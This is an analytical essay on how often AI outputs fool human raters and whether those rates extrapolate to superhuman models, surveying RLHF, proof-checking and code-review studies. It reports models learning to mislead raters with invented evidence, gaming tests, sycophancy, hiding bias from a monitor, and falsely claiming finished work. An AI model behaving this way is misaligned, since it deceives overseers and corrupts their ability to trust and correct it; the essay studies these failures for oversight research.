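# Extrapolating rater-fooling rates from today's tasks to superhuman capability levels

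## What it means to fool a rater and how the rate is measured

Companies that build language models rely on people, called raters, to judge what the models produce. A rater reads an answer or a program and decides whether it is right, or which of two outputs is better. Sometimes a weaker model does this in place of a person. Developers use these judgments to test and train their models. The most dangerous mistake raters make is accepting a wrong output as right, because nobody then goes back to fix it.

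Researchers can measure how often a model fools its raters wherever they already know the correct answer. This is harder when the model is better at the task than the people checking it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Whether error rates from today's tasks predict anything about supervising such systems depends first on what those rates count.

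### How ratings become training

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a rater most commonly sees two or more answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale, for instance from 1 (A is much better) to 5 (B is much better). Chatbot users may instead click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Some early projects offered eight grades of preference but then kept only which answer won. A winning answer can still be wrong, because when both answers are wrong the rater picks the less bad one.

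Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such preferences into training in three steps. First, developers train a model on example questions and answers until it responds like an assistant. Second, they collect preferences over its answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict them by giving higher scores to text that people would probably rate highly. Third, the assistant writes large batches of answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent, so many developers also use AI judges for some of the rating.

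RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training. For mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. They still use RLHF for tasks that are hard to check this way.

None of the three steps of RLHF checks whether an answer is true. An answer is rewarded for scoring well with a model of human opinion, so one that only looks right to people can score as well as one that is right. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early, rather literal case. Researchers were training a robot to grasp objects by asking people to compare video clips of its attempts. The robot ended up placing its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on video. The researchers added visual cues so that raters could judge depth.

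Automatic checkers can have the same weakness, and it is easier to locate in them. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model must use a table in the prompt to convert six digits into a string of twelve, but the checker tests only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose earlier digits are wrong, so copying the hint earns the same reward as solving the problem. Human raters also check only part of an answer, but nobody can list in advance which part.

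Approval can also diverge from quality on tasks with no single correct answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in trials with users, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

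*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, how human raters judge it, and what score it receives in training. A model can raise its training score with outputs that no person would accept, such as a barely readable summary that scores well on an automatic measure. People spot that failure quickly. Fooling a person is harder, since the model does not train on that person's verdicts directly. It is also more harmful, because the person who should have caught the error missed it.

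### Four outcomes and the rates they give

An output is right or wrong, and a rater accepts or rejects it. The invented counts below cover 1,000 outputs.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Output is wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

In an example with 1,000 outputs, 300 are wrong, and raters accept 120 of the wrong outputs and reject 70 of the right ones. The fooling rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, which is 120 of 300, or 40%. The overall rater error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudge, whether by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a right one, which is 190 of 1,000, or 19%. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that raters accept, which is 750 of 1,000, or 75%. The accepted-error rate is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, which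 is 120 of 1,000, or 12%. It equals the share of outputs that are wrong (30%) times the fooling rate (40%).

Someone who relies only on approved work would care about the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 120 of 750, or 16%. A paper could therefore correctly report "human error" from this one table as 40%, 19%, 16% or 12%.

Published work varies in this way. Wen and colleagues compare a model before and after RLHF. They report an "evaluation error rate", which is overall rater error, and a "false positive rate", which is the fooling rate on only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This restriction ensures that the before and after false positive rates cover the same questions, but a fooling rate over all of a model's wrong outputs could differ. Their printed formulas use the symbol for the training score where the text plainly means the human verdict.

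In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same terms the other way round. They study AI judges that look for failures, so a "positive" is an output that the judge flags as wrong. Their false positive rate is therefore the share of correct outputs that the judge flags as wrong, which is 70 of 700, or 10%, in the table. Their true positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches, 60%, so the fooling rate is the remaining 40%. Their false positive rate and that of Wen and colleagues measure different mistakes, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

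Feng and colleagues also connect what a judge reports to what is true:

judged failure rate = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × true failure rate

With the counts above, this gives 0.10 + (0.60 − 0.10) × 0.30 = 0.25, which matches the 250 rejections. Anyone who has measured the judge's two rates on a small set with known answers can solve the equation for the true failure rate using only the judge's verdicts. This fails if the judge flags right and wrong outputs equally often, because its verdicts then carry no information about which outputs are wrong.

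Without those two rates, approval is hard to interpret. Suppose approval rises from 75% to 81% after a round of training. Two different changes could produce this rise. The model may now be right 820 times in 1,000 while raters judge as they did before, in which case accepted errors have fallen from 12% to 7.2% of all outputs. Or the model may be no better and raters now accept 180 of its 300 wrong outputs, in which case accepted errors have risen to 18%.

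### What a measurement needs

Measuring a fooling rate requires ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the rater under test. Wen and colleagues took their ground truth from two existing collections of problems. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the answer to each reading question. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, 34 on average. A program with a fault that no test exposes therefore counts as correct, and a rater who rejects it counts as mistaken.

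Gaps like these can account for most of a result. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined AI judges that check answers against source documents. The labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted one particular false claim. When people reviewed 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms, they found no clear ones: 22 of the answers contained some other real error, two had wrong labels and one was unclear. The gaps made the judges' false-alarm rate look too high, but they can make the fooling rate look too low. This happens if raters overlook the same subtle errors as the people who wrote the answer key, because errors missing from the key are left out of the count of wrong outputs.

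The choice of raters matters as much. Bowman and colleagues had five people answer reading questions without help. One got 89% right, and the other four averaged 49%. The researchers reasonably excluded the strong reader from their results because they wanted people who lacked something the model could supply. With that reader included, average accuracy would have been about 57%. These scores are for answering questions, not judging outputs, but a single unusual rater could similarly distort the results of a panel that small.

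Those readers also had little time. The stories are about 5,000 words long and ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes. Wen and colleagues used the same collection of stories and allowed three minutes, or ten for a program. Time limits like these hinder raters in a way that has little to do with ability, so the resulting rates describe hurried raters. Those may be the right raters to study, since people tend to read chatbot answers quickly, but raters with more time would probably be fooled less often.

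The measured rate also depends on the tools raters have. The programming raters could write their own test cases and run the code, and raters who could only read the code would presumably have missed more faults.

Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. A rater who answered 50% therefore counted as rejecting the output. For programs, raters earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for answering 50%. A rater with no idea could expect $5 on average by feigning certainty. Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. The payments could also change the fooling rate, because an undecided rater who guesses "correct" about a wrong program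 adds to it, while one who reports 50% does not.

Raters in the reading task chose between two answers, so a rater who guessed would accept half of the model's wrong ones. A fooling rate well above 50% on such a task has some cause besides ignorance, perhaps a convincing argument or a habit of trusting the model.

### Fooled or deceived

A rater is fooled when they accept a wrong output as right, regardless of how the output came to be wrong or why it looked right. But deception, as most people use the word, involves intent. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the dictionary definition of lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive, though it adds that no definition is universally accepted.

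Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses two coin flips to show why outputs alone cannot establish intent. One coin decides whether a system will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and does not admit it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the mechanism is designed to influence anyone's beliefs. Shkolnikov argues that deceit requires a system to misrepresent what it knows, with intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective.

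There are many cases between misleading a rater by chance and lying deliberately. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without modelling its owner's beliefs. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, and would play differently against an opponent who reacted differently.

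Placing a model on this ladder is difficult. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. This behaviour could be a plan or a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely, but that only further experiments could settle the question.

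Papers use words like "deceive" and "mislead" differently, so it is easy to read too much into a title. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without reference to intent, as behaviour that induces false beliefs and benefits the system. Wen and colleagues describe models that mislead people and call the effect unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it.

The fooling rate includes both cases where a model fools raters by reflex and cases where it plans to, but forecasters may need to distinguish them. A reflex that training has shaped around one group of raters might work less well on another, whereas a model that reasons about what a particular rater can check could adapt to each rater.

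### The extrapolation question

The capability gap, g, is the model's ability minus the rater's on a given kind of task, so it is negative when the model is weaker and positive when the model is stronger. F(g) is the fooling rate at that gap. Existing measurements mostly cover negative values of g and values near zero. Researchers can produce modest positive gaps by rushing the raters, or by recruiting non-experts and having experts mark the results afterwards, a design known as sandwiching. The problem is to estimate F(g) for a model far above its raters from measurements of models weaker than or level with them, on one kind of task and under fixed rating conditions. The extreme case is a superhuman model, which is better at the task than the best available human experts. A model can be superhuman at one task and mediocre at another, so the problem has no single answer for a model as a whole.

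A forecast has to combine several factors, any of which may change as models improve. The share of outputs that are wrong determines how many chances raters have to be fooled. The capability gap limits which errors a rater could notice even with full attention. Training against ratings can remove the errors that raters catch and leave those they miss, and it may do so more thoroughly as optimisation pressure (how strongly training favours high-scoring outputs) grows. Models may become more persuasive, making the same wrong answer easier to believe. Raters vary in what they know, how readily they defer and what help they have. Beyond the limit of human competence, nobody knows the correct answers, so nobody can simply count how often raters were wrong.

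## Rates measured on reading, coding, mathematics and factual tasks

A forecast of F(g) has to start from measured fooling rates. Wen and colleagues had people judge models' work from before and after RLHF on two quite different tasks. Other researchers have measured how well people check code, proofs, and medical and legal claims. The resulting fooling rates range from about 2% to 70%.

### Reading and programming before and after RLHF

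Wen and colleagues worked with two small open models. Llama-2-7B answered two-choice questions about long stories and articles from the QuALITY dataset and argued for each answer. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset. Both had first learned to imitate good examples. The researchers then trained them further with RLHF and sampled 250 questions per setting. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced them.

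The reading raters were 35 people hired online, who had three minutes per answer. The programming raters were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 reading raters and 20 programming raters, but after a trial round they dismissed those who agreed blindly with the model, cheated or tested carelessly, so the published rates come from the more careful raters.

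The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

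| Setting | Change in approval | Rater error, before and after RLHF | Fooling rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. In programming, approval and rater error both rose by about 14 points, as would be expected if nearly all the new approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, rater error rose much more than approval did, so raters must also have started rejecting more correct answers. They ended up misjudging 58.5% of answers to two-choice questions, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

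Each version's fooling rate is based on only about 100 wrong outputs from the 250 questions, so its margin of error is roughly ten points either way. In each setting, both versions were right or both were wrong on 200 of the questions, in balanced numbers, and the fooling rate counts only those that both got wrong. The two reading rates before RLHF, 41.0% and 46.7%, illustrate this uncertainty, since they describe the same starting model and presumably differ because the questions and judgments did.

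Rises of 18 to 24 points are probably too large to be noise of this kind. A few gullible raters don't explain them either, because error rates rose for 71% of the readers under the task-specific reward model, 76% under the general one, and 90% of the programmers. The raters also tried at least as hard. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

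Raters accepted wrong answers about the stories mainly because the arguments for them became more convincing. The starting model sometimes argued for one choice and ended up defending the other, and raters noticed. After RLHF, the model argued consistently for one choice, using invented evidence, real passages picked selectively, or reasoning with a subtle causal error. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason for agreeing.

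Raters accepted wrong programs because the programs passed the tests the raters wrote. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five. In one case, the rater rejected the starting model's program, which passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and accepted the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters read the code less and tested it more. It also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

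Wen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded true correctness, and had people judge 160 of the questions. The fooling rate rose much less. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters tended to say they were unsure. So the large increases seem to come from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### What the dispute leaves standing

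In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously challenge the reading results. While trying to build on the original code, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

They traced this to the training code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), when the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o, asked whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, judged that it was not for about 86 to 88% of examples. GPT-4o makes mistakes, but it picked the right answer 92 to 95% of the time when given the full story, so the figure is unlikely to be far off. During RLHF, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

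A model in this position mostly can't learn to be right, and the reward model couldn't identify correct answers anyway, so the model can mainly learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues argue that this makes the setup closer to an experiment that deliberately induces misleading behaviour than to ordinary RLHF, which the original paper set out to study.

They then repaired one setting, reading with the general reward model, by giving both models the full story, switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, where the original had stayed near 50%. (The training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.) When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So the missing text explains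 why the model failed to learn, but some of the original pattern must have come from the older model or its prompt, and they didn't separate those two.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check a long article in the time they have. The team also pointed out that popular training software routinely truncates long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

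I find the first part of this reply only half convincing as a description of weak supervision.

Raters in the study were hurried, but they had the whole story on screen, while the reward model had none of it. Cutting the text that the answering model is given is also not a form of weak supervision. The original paper mentions neither choice.

The challenge has limits too. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and nobody judged the repaired model's outputs. That model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and a fooling rate is measured on wrong answers. They reasonably argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, but a model could become more accurate and more persuasive at once. In the programming setting, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This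 may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment.

The human verdicts remain valid despite all of this, because people with the full text in front of them accepted those wrong answers. The rates of 65% and 70% can therefore serve as evidence of how often hurried readers accept wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue without knowing the facts. The rates before RLHF can serve as rough baselines for weak models. But the 24-point rise on reading is not a sound estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The 18-point rise on programming is more usable, if treated as the effect of rewarding programs for passing a couple of easy tests.

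### People checking code

In a more recent study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, whether assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 were correct. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a function's result, and a program can use it to catch errors automatically. The study used 26 short Python functions, each with one right and one wrong assertion.

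The programmers recognised 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, so the fooling rate was 51%. Their confidence was about the same either way, roughly 4 on a scale up to 5. They averaged a little over two minutes per question, and took longer when they caught a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). For one function, which returns the elements that two lists share, only 10% caught the wrong assertion. The assertion looked sensible but failed whenever a shared element appeared more than once in the first list.

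Programmers can do far better than this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected correct and flawed solutions in several fields, with experts' notes on the errors, and measured how well other experts could tell the correct solutions from the flawed ones. For the programming part, GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into working solutions to contest problems. The researchers kept only the programs in which tests confirmed the bug and GPT-4 then failed to detect it. Even so, programmers accepted only about 2% of the flawed programs.

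That is far from the 30% to 48% that Wen and colleagues measured, although raters in both studies checked short Python solutions to contest problems. One likely reason is that Recchia and colleagues made programmers support their verdicts with tests. Anyone who called a program wrong had to supply a test that it failed, and anyone who called it right had to supply four that it passed. The scoring also explains a little of the gap. Recchia and colleagues compared one programmer with another, so a bug that both missed would not count, but their agreement figures allow for only about ten such cases among some 650 programs.

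Neither experiment resembles ordinary code review at a company, where reviewers know the project and nobody holds an answer key. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from that setting.

 

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that developers at the company it covers followed their AI-written changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 points more often than their other changes. But they also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were busier. The difference between the two increases is close to zero, and it would probably be larger if reviewers were letting many more faults through. However, the data can't link a fix to the change that made it necessary, and it doesn't include undiscovered bugs.

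Models now do some of this reviewing. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of them. An acceptance rate doesn't distinguish those 16 from the other 12, but a reviewer that finds a defect and misjudges its importance needs a different remedy from one that never finds it.

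### People checking proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest set of human judgments on AI-written proofs. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, graded 5,062 proofs by six models and found about 43% correct. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, so the judges received nearly all the wrong work as finished proofs.

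Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5%, which is an overall rater error and not a fooling rate. But it is possible to get a rough ceiling from it. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. Suppose that all of them did. The 57% of proofs that were wrong then have to account for all of the disagreement, and if F is the fooling rate,

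0.57 × 2F(1 − F) = 0.096

which gives F of about 9%. The weak point is independence. If an error is subtle enough that both judges miss it, they agree, and the calculation counts them both as right. The true rate could then be higher than 9%. The judges also had a good deal of help, including official solutions where these existed and, after the first several hundred proofs, a list of possible problems drawn up by another model.

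Contest problems have known solutions. For a test closer to research, Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, gave GPT-5 five conjectures that they believed were unpublished, all from their own specialty, a branch of optimisation. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three, though on one of these it refuted the researchers' conjecture and proved a different bound. It failed on the other two, but its proofs looked plausible, even convincing, until a detailed check exposed deep flaws.

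Two failures are too few to estimate a rate, and Feldman and Karbasi caught both. The case is still useful because they were specialists checking work on problems they had chosen themselves, and a first reading was not enough. Raters also have less reason to look for flaws in an approach they already believe in. On the fifth problem, GPT-5 proposed the algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind, and they came to think it might not suffice.

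In research mathematics, the verdicts of the people checking the proofs serve as the answer key. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level problems. Two or three mathematicians refereed each attempt, and 13 of the 16 proofs were flawed. The referees' reports are valuable because they explain each error, but they can't be used to measure the referees' own fooling rate because there is no independent answer to check them against.

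Automatic graders are easier to measure because one can compare them with people. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports that a model's checks had a "false accept" rate of 8.7% on 600 proofs that people had also graded. This appears to be the share of accepted proofs that people rejected, because people accepted 91.3% of the proofs that passed all eight of the model's checks. On that reading, the fooling rate is about 7%. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its grader scored 10.8% of solutions too high by more than one point and 12.2% too low. One cause was treating a fatal gap as a minor omission.

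In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The averages can correlate this strongly even if the grader often accepts wrong proofs, as long as it ranks the models in the right order. The paper recommends keeping people involved in grading individual solutions.

### Experts checking factual claims

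The medical part of FindTheFlaws has the highest fooling rate for experts. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 exam questions so that GPT-4 answered 80% of them incorrectly. They set aside 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians had reached the official answer. On the remaining 222, other clinicians recognised 92% of GPT-4's right answers but accepted 56% of its wrong ones. The model o3-mini accepted 22% of the wrong ones.

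The 56% may overstate how often clinicians were fooled, because doctors disagree about these questions. The clinicians who annotated the set could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, yet individually they matched the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. The exam follows American practice, while most of the annotators trained in Britain. Some of the clinicians counted as accepting a wrong answer may have disagreed with the exam. Choosing questions that GPT-4 got wrong probably also raised the rate, since questions that mislead a strong model may mislead doctors toward the same wrong answers.

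Annotators' expectations can matter too. Partway through, the researchers told the annotators that the model did badly on these questions. One annotator's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the others' agreement hardly changed.

Experts did much better when they judged single sentences from model-written arguments. They accepted 18% of flawed sentences about law, 13% of those about the grammar of Lojban (an invented language), and 10% of those about surgery. The surgery figure comes from majority votes of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences. All three rates are probably too low, because the researchers removed every sentence on which the original reviewers had disagreed, and these were presumably the hard ones. They made up about a fifth of the sentences in law and surgery and a sixth in Lojban.

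### Why the rates do not lie on one curve

| Task | Raters | Time per judgment | Model that did the work | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model (Wen and colleagues) | 35 hired readers | up to 3 minutes | Llama-2-7B | 41% before RLHF, 65% after |
| Reading, general reward model (same experiment) | 35 hired readers | up to 3 minutes | Llama-2-7B | 47% before RLHF, 70% after |
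| Contest programs (same experiment) | 10 students | up to 10 minutes | Deepseek-Coder-7B | 30% before RLHF, 48% after |
| Assertions about code (Kaufman and colleagues) | 86 programmers | about 2 minutes | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 51% |
| Contest programs with planted bugs (Recchia and colleagues) | paid programmers | unspecified | GPT-4 | 2% |
| Hard medical questions (same collection) | clinicians | unspecified | GPT-4 | 56% |
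| Sentences about law (same collection) | one lawyer per sentence | unspecified | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 18% |
| Sentences about Lojban (same collection) | one expert | unspecified | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 13% |
| Sentences about surgery (same collection) | majority of three clinicians | unspecified | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 10% |
| Contest proofs (Dekoninck and colleagues) | 13 former contestants | unspecified | six models from 2025 | about 9%, if judges err independently |

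None of these experiments measured the model and its raters on a common scale, so they don't provide the capability gaps needed to fit a trend line to these rates. The reading experiment also shows that the gap alone doesn't determine the fooling rate. Llama-2-7B answered about half of the questions correctly both before and after RLHF, and the raters came from the same pool, so the gap hardly changed, but the fooling rate rose by about 24 points.

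Some of the wrong outputs were a model's ordinary mistakes, some were mistakes on questions researchers had picked because the model failed them, and some were bugs a model had planted on request. How often planted bugs fool raters may be a poor guide to how often raters miss the errors a model makes when it is trying to answer correctly, or when training has rewarded it for looking right.

The same percentage means different things in different rows. On the two-choice reading task, 47% is roughly what guessing would produce, but it would be much more surprising if a mathematician accepted 47% of wrong proofs. An error in a single sentence is also easier to find than one in a long proof, and a programmer who must write a failing test will look harder for bugs than one who only has to tick a box.

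GPT-4's results show how much these differences matter. It produced both the lowest rate in the table, 2%, and the 56% rate on medical questions. Olympiad contestants checked the strongest models' work, often with the official solution beside them, so the lower rates for those models (about 9%, compared with 30% to 70% for the two small models) may not mean that people get harder to fool as models improve.

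## Why the number of accepted errors can fall while raters get worse

The accepted-error rate is the fooling rate, F(g), times the share of outputs that are wrong. As models improve, the fooling rate can rise while the share of wrong outputs falls. Even a perfect forecast of F(g) would therefore not be a forecast of harm, because raters have few errors to accept when a model is rarely wrong.

Suppose a model is wrong on 50% of its tasks and raters accept 40% of its wrong outputs. Accepted errors are 20% of all outputs. A better model is wrong on 10% of the same tasks, but its mistakes are more plausible and raters accept 80% of them. Accepted errors fall to 8% of all outputs, even though raters miss twice the share of errors. Then people give the better model harder tasks, and it is wrong on 50% of them. If raters still accept 80% of its wrong outputs, accepted errors rise to 40%, double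 the original figure.

The table adds one assumption, that raters accept 90% of right outputs in every case.

| | Wrong outputs | Fooling rate | Accepted errors | Caught errors | Approval rate | Share of approved work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 65% | 31% |
| Better model, same tasks | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 89% | 9% |
| Better model, harder tasks | 50% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 85% | 47% |

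Approval rises from 65% in the top row to 85% in the bottom row, but nearly half of the approved work in the bottom row is wrong. The number of errors that raters catch is equally misleading, because it falls from 30 to 10 per 100 outputs even though the model is wrong just as often in both rows.

This arithmetic gives a reason for optimism, though, because a fooling rate can't exceed 100%. One that starts at 40% can grow by a factor of 2.5 at most. As long as the tasks stay the same, if the model's error rate falls by a larger factor, the number of accepted errors falls too, even if raters end up accepting every error.

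### Harder tasks for stronger models

People usually give a better model harder tasks. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* reproduces launch text in which the company describes users handing over their hardest coding work, of a kind that used to need close supervision. The text is marketing and gives no figures, but it describes both harder work, which raises the share of outputs that are wrong, and looser supervision, which probably raises the fooling rate.

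The work may also become harder to check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They expect AI agents that do safety research to take on more of the fuzzy tasks over time. At first, people set the targets and interpret the results of the experiments that agents run. Later, agents propose the methods and put together the safety assessments, while people review the output much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant.

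An average over all tasks can hide this shift. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of easy tasks, where raters accept 40% of its errors, and on 50% of hard tasks, where they accept 80%. Accepted errors then make up 0.8% of outputs on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. The overall rate is 4.7% if one task in ten is hard and 20.4% if half are, although neither the model nor the raters have changed.

Now replace the model with one that is wrong on 1% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, with the same raters. On the half-hard mix, accepted errors are 16.2%. That is more than three times the old model's 4.7% on the old mix, although the new model is better at both kinds of task. (Statisticians call this sort of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

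Averages cause a second problem for anyone who takes the two rates from different places. On the half-hard mix, the first model's average error rate is 26%, and the plain average of the two fooling rates is 60%. Multiplying these gives 15.6%, well short of the true 20.4%. The missing part is a covariance:

accepted-error rate = average error rate × average fooling rate + covariance of the two rates across tasks

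The covariance is positive when raters are easily fooled on the same tasks that the model often gets wrong. A forecaster can avoid the problem by pooling all the wrong outputs and measuring the share that raters accept, which gives a fooling rate of 78% here and the right product. But this requires both rates to come from the same tasks. A forecaster will usually have an error rate from a benchmark and a fooling rate from a rater experiment on different tasks, and their product could be too low or too high.

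### One severe error against many small ones

Even a correct count of accepted errors gives a misleading comment in a program the same weight as a wrong drug dose. Expected harm is the sum, over all kinds of error, of how often the model makes that error, times how often raters accept it, times how much harm it does.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives a rough idea of how widely the harm varies. The project collected 3,607 unverified public reports of AI agents misbehaving, from places such as GitHub and Hacker News, and used a language model to label them. It labeled 41% of the incidents negligible, 38% minor, 17% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

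Suppose a negligible incident does no harm, a minor one does 1 unit of harm, a significant one 10 and a severe one 100. The 121 severe incidents then account for 62% of the total harm. If harm triples at each step instead of increasing tenfold, they account for 25%. Either way, a model could halve its accepted errors and still do more harm, if the errors it stopped making were mostly small ones. The reports are also a poor sample of accepted errors, since somebody noticed a problem in every case.

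The harm from an accepted error depends partly on how soon someone finds it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields, later work exposes errors that an earlier check missed. They argue that the safety assessment of a new model is different, because a company could rely on a mistaken assessment and deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

### How often models hand in bad work

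There is a fair amount of evidence from 2026 on how often models cheat or misreport their work, but none of these tests measured how often people believed the result. A cheating rate of 45% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of users would be fooled.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that such behaviour gets worse on harder tasks. They cite two results from the extreme case of coding tasks that are impossible to complete, where the only good outcome is for the model to report that it failed. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

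OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) confirms the 29%, which comes from the outside evaluator Apollo Research. GPT-5.5 did much worse on this test than GPT-5.4 (7%) and GPT-5.3 Codex (10%), but it showed no deceptive actions on any of Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

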